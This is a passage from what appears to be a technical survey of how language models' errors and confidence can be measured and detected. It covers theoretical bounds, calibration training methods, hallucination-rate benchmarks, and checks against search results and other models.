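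Larger models can also store more. The tiny transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters could hold about 260 million facts at 7.6 bits each. Guo and Li argue that far less memory is left for random facts in practice, because common training methods discourage memorization and models first learn grammar and other regularities, which reduce loss more. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on facts about invented people who appeared four times in its training data.

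Extra training on a particular set of facts can increase the memory a model devotes to them, and a search engine or database adds memory outside the model. Storage may not be the main problem for large models. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, these models often failed to recall facts they had encoded.

Some methods may also detect an error that has a high score. If several false candidates tie for the top score, the model may name a different one each time, so asking more than once can expose the error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), each of four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The results below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

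| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%; 61% | 28%; 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%; 42% | 44%; 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%; 36% | 47%; 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%; 34% | 30%; 20% |

Repeating each question once caught about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. As a yes-or-no score, this check would have an AUROC of roughly 0.63 to 0.77. Many errors on hard questions are therefore unstable enough to catch this way, but a substantial minority are not.

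### A lower bound on how often models err

In Guo and Li's setting, a model makes errors even though it has seen every fact. Kalai and colleagues study facts that a model has never seen. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of their work, they prove a lower bound on the error rate of models trained only to predict text.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, perhaps in an obituary. By a classic estimate from Alan Turing, the share of a sample that appears only once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday questions would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and it would get nearly all of these wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

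error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one form of miscalibration. With a billion examples and no miscalibration, an *s* of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 19%. With a million examples, it guarantees only about 8%.

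An earlier form of this result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or models declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the earlier bound becomes uninformative when the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, though an additional assumption fixes this.

The bound concerns how many errors a model makes, and those errors could still be easy to detect. For example, a model could give each birthday it knows a probability close to 1 and, for anyone else, give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It would get almost every unseen birthday wrong, as the bound requires, but its token probabilities would separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Errors are much harder to detect in Guo and Li's solution, because they have the same score as facts.

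The bound is also weak for facts that training text repeats often, such as the capitals of countries, and it does not prevent a model from learning to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could look up a fixed set of answers, reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error. This program would be poorly calibrated in their sense because it would not reproduce the probabilities of the training text. They conclude that hallucination is not an inherent defect of language models.

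### Whether a detector can learn from correct examples alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector could work even with unlimited time and computing power. Their detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

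Detecting whether a language model makes false statements, using only examples of true ones, is provably exactly as hard as identifying the full set of true statements from those examples, which researchers have known since the 1960s to be impossible in most cases. For example, suppose a model can produce every statement on an endless list. In one possible world all the statements are true, and in each of the others only a finite number are. However many true statements a detector has seen, they might be the only true ones. If it declares the model free of errors, it could be wrong, and if it never does, it fails in the world where every statement is true.

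Detection becomes possible if the detector also receives false statements labeled as false, because it can check whether the model would produce any of them. If the model produces falsehoods, one of them will eventually appear among the labeled examples.

Probes train on both right and wrong answers, so the impossibility result does not apply to them. The positive result helps them little, because Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many examples would be enough. Their detector also gives a single result for the whole model and does not rank individual answers.

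Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves a different impossibility result, which treats an answer as the outcome of a competition between parts of the model. Under certain conditions, such as when those parts assign different probabilities to the word that actually comes next, the combined answer carries more confidence than the parts justify. This can happen with right answers as well as wrong ones. Karpowicz also argues that no internal signal can guarantee truth in the worst case. However, a score that fails in the worst case can still rank most pairs of answers correctly.

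### Why the memory argument does not set a limit at 0.95

In Guo and Li's solution, AUROC rises steadily with memory, with no threshold at 0.95. Reaching 0.95 takes from about 3 to more than 11 bits of memory per fact, depending on the number of candidates and how independent they are.

A model could even reach an AUROC of 0.95 without more memory by remembering fewer facts. AUROC includes only the right answers a model gives, so forgetting a fact lowers accuracy but need not lower AUROC. According to the formula for yes-or-no decisions, a model with 3.3 bits per fact could keep 57% of its facts and accept only 0.5% of false statements. With 20 candidates per question, its AUROC would be about 0.95 instead of 0.56. Log-loss discourages this solution because it penalizes forgotten facts heavily, and tests that reward only accuracy also discourage it.

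## Training models to judge their own knowledge

Training usually rewards a model for giving right answers, not for identifying which of its answers are right. Several recent methods train for both. They make a model's stated confidence much better calibrated, but they bring a smaller improvement in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both gains shrink on questions unlike those used in training. One likely reason is that on unfamiliar topics, trained confidence mostly reflects how strongly the model favors one answer, so it stays high for errors the model makes every time.

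### Training on the model's own samples

The simplest recipe shows a model many examples of suitable confidence. Steyvers and colleagues made theirs in four steps:

1. Ask the model each training question several times and group the answers by meaning.
2. Take the most common answer and calculate its share of the samples.
3. Convert that share into a confidence. If answers with a 90% share are right 80% of the time, the target is about 80%.
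4. Train the model to give the most common answer together with this number.

The trained model needs only one response to state its confidence, so users avoid the cost of repeated sampling.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA, school math and academic multiple-choice questions together raised its AUROC on new TriviaQA questions from 0.75 to 0.86, while its accuracy hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73. Calibration error on TruthfulQA also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, but the increase was not statistically significant.

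This recipe can train a model to be confident in its mistakes. If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, that answer has a 100% share and gets the highest confidence target.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model try out responses and strengthens those that earn a high reward. In the ordinary version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards":

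reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2. A right answer scores 0.99 at 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.2.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating exactly p as its confidence. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

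Log-loss lacks this second property. If it replaced the squared term, the expected reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A model with a 50% chance of being right would then get a higher expected reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, since the reward for that is exactly 0.

The Brier score rewards a model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, as well as for calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 0.6 confidence loses an average of 0.24 points per answer, while one that states 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one loses nothing. But the reward can only encourage a model to use the information it has about its errors.

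Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs of text with each question. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model had to judge whether the remaining text contained enough to answer. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.69 and cut its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy. However, the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities already had an AUROC of 0.72 on these questions, so they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence did.

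Across six other question sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, RLCR did better than token probability, with an average AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60.

### Teaching a model to state its probe's score

A probe often ranks answers better than stated confidence does, but users of a commercial model can't read its hidden states. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe to train the model's stated confidence, a method they call Probe-SD (SD stands for self-distillation):

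1. The model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times, reasoning in writing and stating a confidence each time.
2. The probe scores every response.
3. Software replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and at the end.
4. Another language model rejects responses whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.
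5. The researchers train the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and gave its confidence as 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 66, so the training example kept "York" and changed only the confidence, to 66.

Replacing the numbers with the probe's scores accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. Training on the same kind of responses with the numbers unchanged gave a calibration error of 0.522 outside TriviaQA, close to the original model's 0.542. Training with the probe's scores reduced it to 0.113.

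Xi and colleagues also tried replacing each probe score with the share of the 20 answers that were right. This share more accurately estimated how often the model answered a training question correctly, but training on it gave a lower AUROC outside TriviaQA, 0.747 compared with 0.783. They suggest that a model can learn to state what its hidden states already contain. If those states contain no sign that a question is hard, the model can only memorize the number for that question, which won't help with new ones.

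### Why calibration improves more than AUROC

The table compares the methods so far. For RLCR, "before" means the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Method | Test questions | AUROC, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on samples | TriviaQA | 0.75; 0.86 | 0.42; 0.08 |
| Training on samples | TruthfulQA (not in training) | 0.67; 0.73 | 0.10; 0.18 |
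| RLCR | HotpotQA | 0.50; 0.69 | 0.37; 0.03 |
| RLCR | Six sets not in training | 0.50; 0.68 | 0.46; 0.21 |
| Probe-SD, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 0.825; 0.928 | 0.178; 0.024 |
| Probe-SD, Qwen3-14B | Three sets not in training | 0.715; 0.783 | 0.542; 0.113 |

Outside its training set, Probe-SD removed about four-fifths of the calibration error but only about a quarter of the pairs in which a wrong answer got higher confidence than a right one. Much of the calibration error came from general overconfidence, which a model can reduce by lowering its stated confidence in every answer. Rescaling Qwen3-14B's original confidence numbers to fit TriviaQA cut the calibration error on the other three sets from 0.542 to 0.274 and left AUROC unchanged.

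The best-calibrated method is not always the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final confidence number, had a higher AUROC than Probe-SD on those three sets (0.815 versus 0.783) but also a slightly higher calibration error.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, found a similar split when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with two rewards. One was based on the Brier score. The other rewarded the model for matching a target calculated from how much its sampled answers varied. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the Brier reward gave the higher AUROC (0.834 compared with 0.815) but more than twice the calibration error (0.157 compared with 0.072). On math problems not used in training, AUROC was about 0.67 with both rewards, but the calibration error was 0.333 with the Brier reward and 0.032 with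 the other.

### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what trained confidence actually measures. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. This format let them read the probability that a model gave to each option and calculate two quantities for every question. *Accuracy* is the probability of the correct option. *Consistency* measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

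consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. These invented answers to the question about Australia's capital show how the two can differ:

| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
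| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A confidence score that follows consistency would treat the first two rows alike.

The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. For each model, the researchers trained a small add-on and a linear probe to predict the model's accuracy as closely as possible. They held out entire topics for testing. In medicine these were ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, and in arithmetic they were easy multiplications.

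Before training, the percentages the models stated had an average correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from a change in method, since the researchers read the later predictions from the probe rather than from the model's text.

The results for Qwen3.5-9B depended strongly on the subject.

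| Test questions | Correlation of trained confidence with accuracy | Correlation of trained confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the plot of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped. Confidence was high where the model was almost certain to be right, lower where it was unsure, and high again on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option and its accuracy was near zero. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although true accuracy often did.

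Yax and colleagues attribute the contrast to how close the test questions were to the training questions. Easy multiplication resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication that the models had trained on, while skin diseases are a separate topic from pharmacology or surgery. They checked this explanation by testing every trained model on every subject. After training on arithmetic, models' judgments followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medical and academic questions. After training on medical or academic questions, their judgments followed consistency on every subject, including arithmetic, so the contrast is not simply due to arithmetic being an easy subject for self-judgment.

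The same pattern appeared for individual questions. For each of 38,581 test questions, the researchers measured the average distance to the 100 most similar training questions. As this distance grew, confidence moved away from accuracy and closer to consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

Early in training, the models also learned to follow consistency when predicting their accuracy. With more training on medical and academic questions, they predicted their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly but still followed consistency on the test topics. They had apparently memorized which training questions they got wrong, much as one would expect from Xi and colleagues' explanation.

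Familiarity may not fully explain the 0.99 on arithmetic, because knowing that a topic is easy or hard would not reveal which particular questions the model gets wrong. The add-on trained on about 108,000 arithmetic questions, so it may have learned to work out the answers and check whether the original model preferred the right option. Yax and colleagues did not test this possibility. Checking answers this way would not help with an unfamiliar fact that the model can't work out.

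Confidence that follows consistency is still useful, because when a capable model strongly favors one answer, that answer is usually right. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics is far better than 0.04. But the method fails on the errors that are already hardest to catch. Xi and colleagues found the same problem with Probe-SD. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the trained model stayed confident too.

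Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable from within the model, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. That may be too pessimistic, since a probe in Tan and colleagues' tests ranked right answers above repeated errors far more often than semantic entropy did. But the probe used the model's answer, whereas Yax and colleagues' models predicted their accuracy before answering. Yax and colleagues also report correlations rather than AUROC, so we can't tell from their results how often the trained confidence is higher for a wrong answer than for a right one.

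### Rewarding models for knowing whether they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say whether they know an answer. Their method, ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), uses trial and error:

1. Make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters.
2. Ask each copy TriviaQA questions and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows each answer.
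3. Score each copy with the rewards below.
4. Combine the random changes, giving more weight to those from high-scoring copies, and apply the result to the model. Then repeat the process.

| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the reward depended only on whether a model's claim to know the answer matched the correctness of its answer, the model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and saying that it doesn't know. Under the rewards actually used, giving a wrong answer on purpose never earns more than giving a right one.

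Park and colleagues measured AUROC with the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. On TriviaQA, it reached about 0.75 for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 0.601. The model predicts whether it knows the answer without having its own answer in the input, so the AUROC mainly measures how well the model separates questions it can answer from those it can't.

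The skill carried over to a kind of prompt the 3-billion-parameter model had never been trained on. When the researchers invited it to reply "I don't know", the share of questions it either answered correctly or was right to decline rose from 60% to 78%.

In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned facts about fictional events and then went through ESMA training on TriviaQA. Its ability to say which questions about those events it could answer improved from a d′ of 0.20 to 0.65. Under the equal bell curves used earlier, this is a rise in AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.68. The model can't have relied on how famous the subjects were, since they were invented. However, the researchers did not test whether its replies depend on how accurate its answers are or only on how consistent they are, so a model trained this way may still claim to know the answers to questions it always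 gets wrong.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a d′ of about 0.95 on the same test, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.75. ESMA thus brought much smaller models to about the same level on TriviaQA, but well short of an AUROC of 0.95.

### How often deployed models guess

Companies rarely publish how well their models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The best-known public figures instead show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. They come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed to penalize wrong guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it and calculates

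hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate's denominator includes every question the model did not answer correctly, so the rate differs from the share of all answers that are wrong.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
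| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the medium-effort figure for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The other three figures come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

A model can know a lot and still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra comes second. Fable also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrong. That is about 57% of the questions it does not get right, a hallucination rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

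A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

### Why a guessing rate does not reveal discrimination

A hallucination rate is measured at a single threshold for answering. A model can lower it by declining more questions, even if it gets no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To measure that ability, researchers would also need to know how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

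Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If the decision to answer or decline serves as a yes-or-no score, its AUROC is

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers given − share of wrong answers given)

Both shares depend on the answers that the model withheld.

| Declined questions it would have got right | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | AUROC |
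|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.90 |
| 20 of 40 | 50 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.69 |
| 33 of 40 | 50 of 83 | 10 of 17 | 0.51 |

A model that is good at recognizing its errors could produce the same published figures as one that declines to answer almost at random.

Models sometimes say they do not know an answer that they can give. Park and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking for an answer even when the model said it did not know. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it did not know the answer to about 18% of the TriviaQA questions, but it answered 82% of those questions correctly when asked directly. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding figures were 7% and 54%. The questions in AA-Omniscience are harder, so models may make this mistake less often there.

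The best threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the net score, a well-calibrated model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A hospital might want a threshold of 95%, which would lower both the hallucination rate and the number of right answers. Comparing models fairly would require results at several thresholds, or at least a second round in which each model has to answer the questions it declined.

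## Checking answers against outside evidence

A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital can seem as confident as one that answers correctly. An encyclopedia would reveal the mistake because it contains information that the model lacks or failed to recall. Researchers get this kind of information mainly by searching documents or asking other models the same question. Both methods can catch errors that a model's own signals miss, but neither reaches an AUROC of 0.95 in the tests of short factual answers described below.

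### A different question from self-knowledge

Checking an answer against search results tests whether the answer is right, not whether the model can tell that it is right. A perfect check would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 1 even if the model's stated confidence were random.

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) describes a system that keeps newly taught facts in a store outside the model. A separate program measures how unfamiliar a concept is compared with that store. This program separated taught concepts from never-taught ones with a score of 0.966, where 0.5 is chance. The model's stated confidence scored 0.618, and its token probabilities scored 0.292 because the model tended to claim knowledge of invented concepts. The program's score is not evidence that the model knows what it knows, because the score depends on the outside store.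 It also doesn't measure correctness, because a model can still answer wrongly about a concept it was taught.

### Checking an answer by search

A typical search check has four steps:

1. Turn the question and the model's answer into a search query.
2. Retrieve the documents that match it best.
3. Have a language model compare the answer with the relevant passages.
4. Convert the result into a score.

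If a model says that Geoffrey Hinton received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, a search might find a list of recipients that has Michio Sugeno for that year. The system evaluated in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) returns a verdict of confirmed, refuted or uncertain, along with a confidence between 0 and 1.

Few studies report AUROC values for search checks on short factual answers. In *TruthTorchLM*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025) compared a check that uses Google search with many other methods on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives some of their results.

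| Signal | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Google search check | 0.672 | 0.779 |
| Collaboration among several models | 0.632 | 0.778 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.759 | 0.836 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.813 |
| LARS, a score trained on graded answers | 0.861 | 0.852 |

The search check did worse than asking the model how confident it was. That result also depends on the query, the pages found and the model that reads them, so it doesn't show that the web contains less information than the model. The search method dates from 2023 and both tested models are old, so a current system may do much better.

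Searching before answering does not make a model's stated confidence accurate. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested two models that search the web to answer hard questions. When they stated 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right. Their confidence still helped to rank the answers, since almost none of the answers below 70% confidence were right.

### How search checks fail

Sometimes no document contains the answer. This is most likely for obscure subjects, which are also the ones that models know least about. A search engine usually returns its closest matches anyway, so the checker has to notice that none of them is relevant.

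Jiang and colleagues found that detecting whether a collection contains any relevant document requires a different score from the one that best predicts whether the top search result is relevant. They ranked 5,183 scientific abstracts by how well each matched a claim. The gap between the two highest match scores predicted whether the top abstract was relevant with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.764 for the highest score alone. But when they removed some abstracts, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting whether any relevant abstract remained, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70.

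A source can also be wrong. A checker using the TriviaQA answer key that credited Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles would reject the correct answer, eight. Finding the same claim on several websites helps little if they all copied it from one source.

Finally, the checker can misread a good source. *SURE-RAG* (2026) trained a checker to judge whether retrieved passages support an answer. The checker scored 0.91 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.84 when it could no longer use retrieval scores that were a by-product of how the test was built. The test also contained mistakes. GPT-4o reviewed 300 examples meant to refute an answer and agreed that only 260 did.

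A simple model shows how these failures limit AUROC. Suppose a check reaches a verdict on a share *c* of answers and calls the rest uncertain, and a share *e* of its verdicts are wrong. Assume that both rates are the same for right and wrong answers, and rank confirmed answers above uncertain ones and uncertain ones above refuted ones. Now take a random pair of a right and a wrong answer. If both are uncertain, which happens with probability (1 − c)², the pair earns half a point. Any other pair earns 1 − e on average, so

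AUROC = (1 − e) × [1 − (1 − c)²] + ½(1 − c)²

| Answers with a verdict | No wrong verdicts | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.800 |
| 70% | 0.955 | 0.910 | 0.864 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 0.946 | 0.896 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.900 |

A check that is never wrong can leave 30% of answers without a verdict and still exceed an AUROC of 0.95. A check that gets 5% of its verdicts wrong reaches 0.95 only if it gives a verdict on every answer. A good confidence score for each verdict could raise these values, because it would also rank answers that received the same verdict.

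### Retrieval for rare diseases

Retrieval can help most where models remember little. The conventional program in the rare-disease study by Jiang and colleagues ranks 8,553 diseases by how well their stored profiles match a patient's findings. It produces its own diagnosis instead of checking a language model's, and its confidence is the gap between the scores of its top two diseases.

The program's first choice was right 74% to 81% of the time on the 10% of ultra-rare cases where this gap was largest. Four small language models were right on 2% to 18% of the cases they selected by their stated confidence. The comparison is uneven because one of these models selected 92% of all cases. But the four models diagnosed so few ultra-rare cases correctly that each would have been right on less than half of its top 10% even if it had ranked its answers perfectly. The program's advantage therefore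 comes largely from diagnosing more cases correctly overall.

Larger models closed most of the gap. When versions of DeepSeek-V4 were limited to the 10% of their answers with the highest confidence, the program led by about 2 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The 74% to 81% may also be too high, because the patient records and the disease profiles draw partly on the same publications. With findings that came only from the patient's own case report excluded, the program was right on about 26% of all ultra-rare cases, but a stricter control lowered this to 5.2%. Under both controls, accuracy on the most confident cases was about 2.4 to 3.3 times as high as on all cases, which implies that only about 12% to 17% of the most confident diagnoses would be right under the stricter control.

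The selection also favors patients with detailed records. Among 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, the program never marked a diagnosis as confident, although it was nearly as accurate for them as for patients with eight to eleven findings.

### Why agreement between models has limits

A system can check an answer against other models by giving them the same question, grouping their answers by meaning and counting how many agree with the original. This works well if the models have learned the same facts but make different mistakes.

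Suppose model A answers a set of questions and model B answers them again as a check. If B's answers match a share *x* of A's right answers and a share *y* of A's wrong ones, agreement is a yes-or-no score with an AUROC of ½ + ½(*x* − *y*).

B confirms a wrong answer from A only if B is also wrong and makes the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures these two conditions separately. In the table, B confirms 90% of A's right answers and is wrong on 60% of the questions A gets wrong.

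| When both are wrong, how often they give the same answer | A's wrong answers that B confirms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.80 |
| 87% | 52% | 0.69 |

B fails to confirm a tenth of A's right answers, so the AUROC would be only 0.95 even if the models never made the same mistake, and any mistakes they share lower it further.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

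Models probably make the same mistakes less often when they aren't choosing from a short list of options. In Tan and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, a second model seldom shared the errors that the first made repeatedly.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that confident errors on hard science questions recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another than their accuracy suggests.

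### Choosing a second model

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied models that accept or reject fixed claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share that both accept would be 0.5% if their errors were independent. If the first model also accepted every false claim that the second accepts, that share would be 5%, ten times as high.

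People often suggest pairing models from different families (series built by different developers). For one kind of probe, this lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would reduce the share of false claims that both models accept from 2.9% to 2.2%. The measured rate also fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The second model's accuracy generally matters more than who built it.

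Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that two models accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

### Measured gains from a second opinion

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, scored an answer by how much its meaning differs from other models' answers:

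disagreement = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers

If one model always answers "Hinton" and the others always answer "Hopfield", the first model's answers agree with each other, but a score based on agreement between models marks them as doubtful. The main experiments compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one model, so both methods used ten answers.

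Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the answer instead of writing its own. They measured how surprising the second model found the answer's tokens:

surprise = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ))

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability that the second model gives to token i, and n is the number of tokens. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98, the surprise is about 1.3. If the first probability were 0.01, the surprise would be about 4.8.

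The table compares each method with a signal from the answering model alone. The averages over five models are calculated from the paper's results.

| Answering model | Questions | Own signal | Cross-model signal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.70 | Hamidieh and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.58 | Hamidieh and colleagues |
| Five open models, average | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | Hamidieh and colleagues |
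| Five open models, average | NQ-open | 0.68 | 0.73 | Hamidieh and colleagues |
| All pairs of models, average | TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.75 | Gorbett and Jana |
| Llama 1B, read by Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.94 | Gorbett and Jana |
| Qwen 7B, read by Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.75 | Gorbett and Jana |

Disagreement between models typically adds about 0.05 to the AUROC. The gain of 0.11 for GPT-4o is over a weak baseline, well below the 0.75 that Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured for sampling agreement with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Hamidieh and colleagues also used only 100 questions from most sets, so small differences could be due to chance. The effect also varies widely between models. On NQ-open, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5 7B but fell from 0.81 to 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. When a model knows an answer that the others don't, their disagreement lowers the score of a right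 answer.

On TriviaQA, the surprise score tended to work better when the second model was much more accurate than the first. In one test with two models of nearly equal accuracy, the surprise score's AUROC was 0.42, below chance, while the answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the difference in accuracy between the models hardly mattered, and the highest scores came from pairs of similar-sized models from different families. The surprise score takes little computation because the second model only has to read the answer once. Gorbett and Jana estimate that semantic entropy with ten samples requires at least ten times as much.

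### Confidence that 20 models share

Other models' confidence is also less independent than one might expect. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer each of 1,000 general-knowledge questions. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading test, with the passages removed. Each model replied yes or no before trying to answer.

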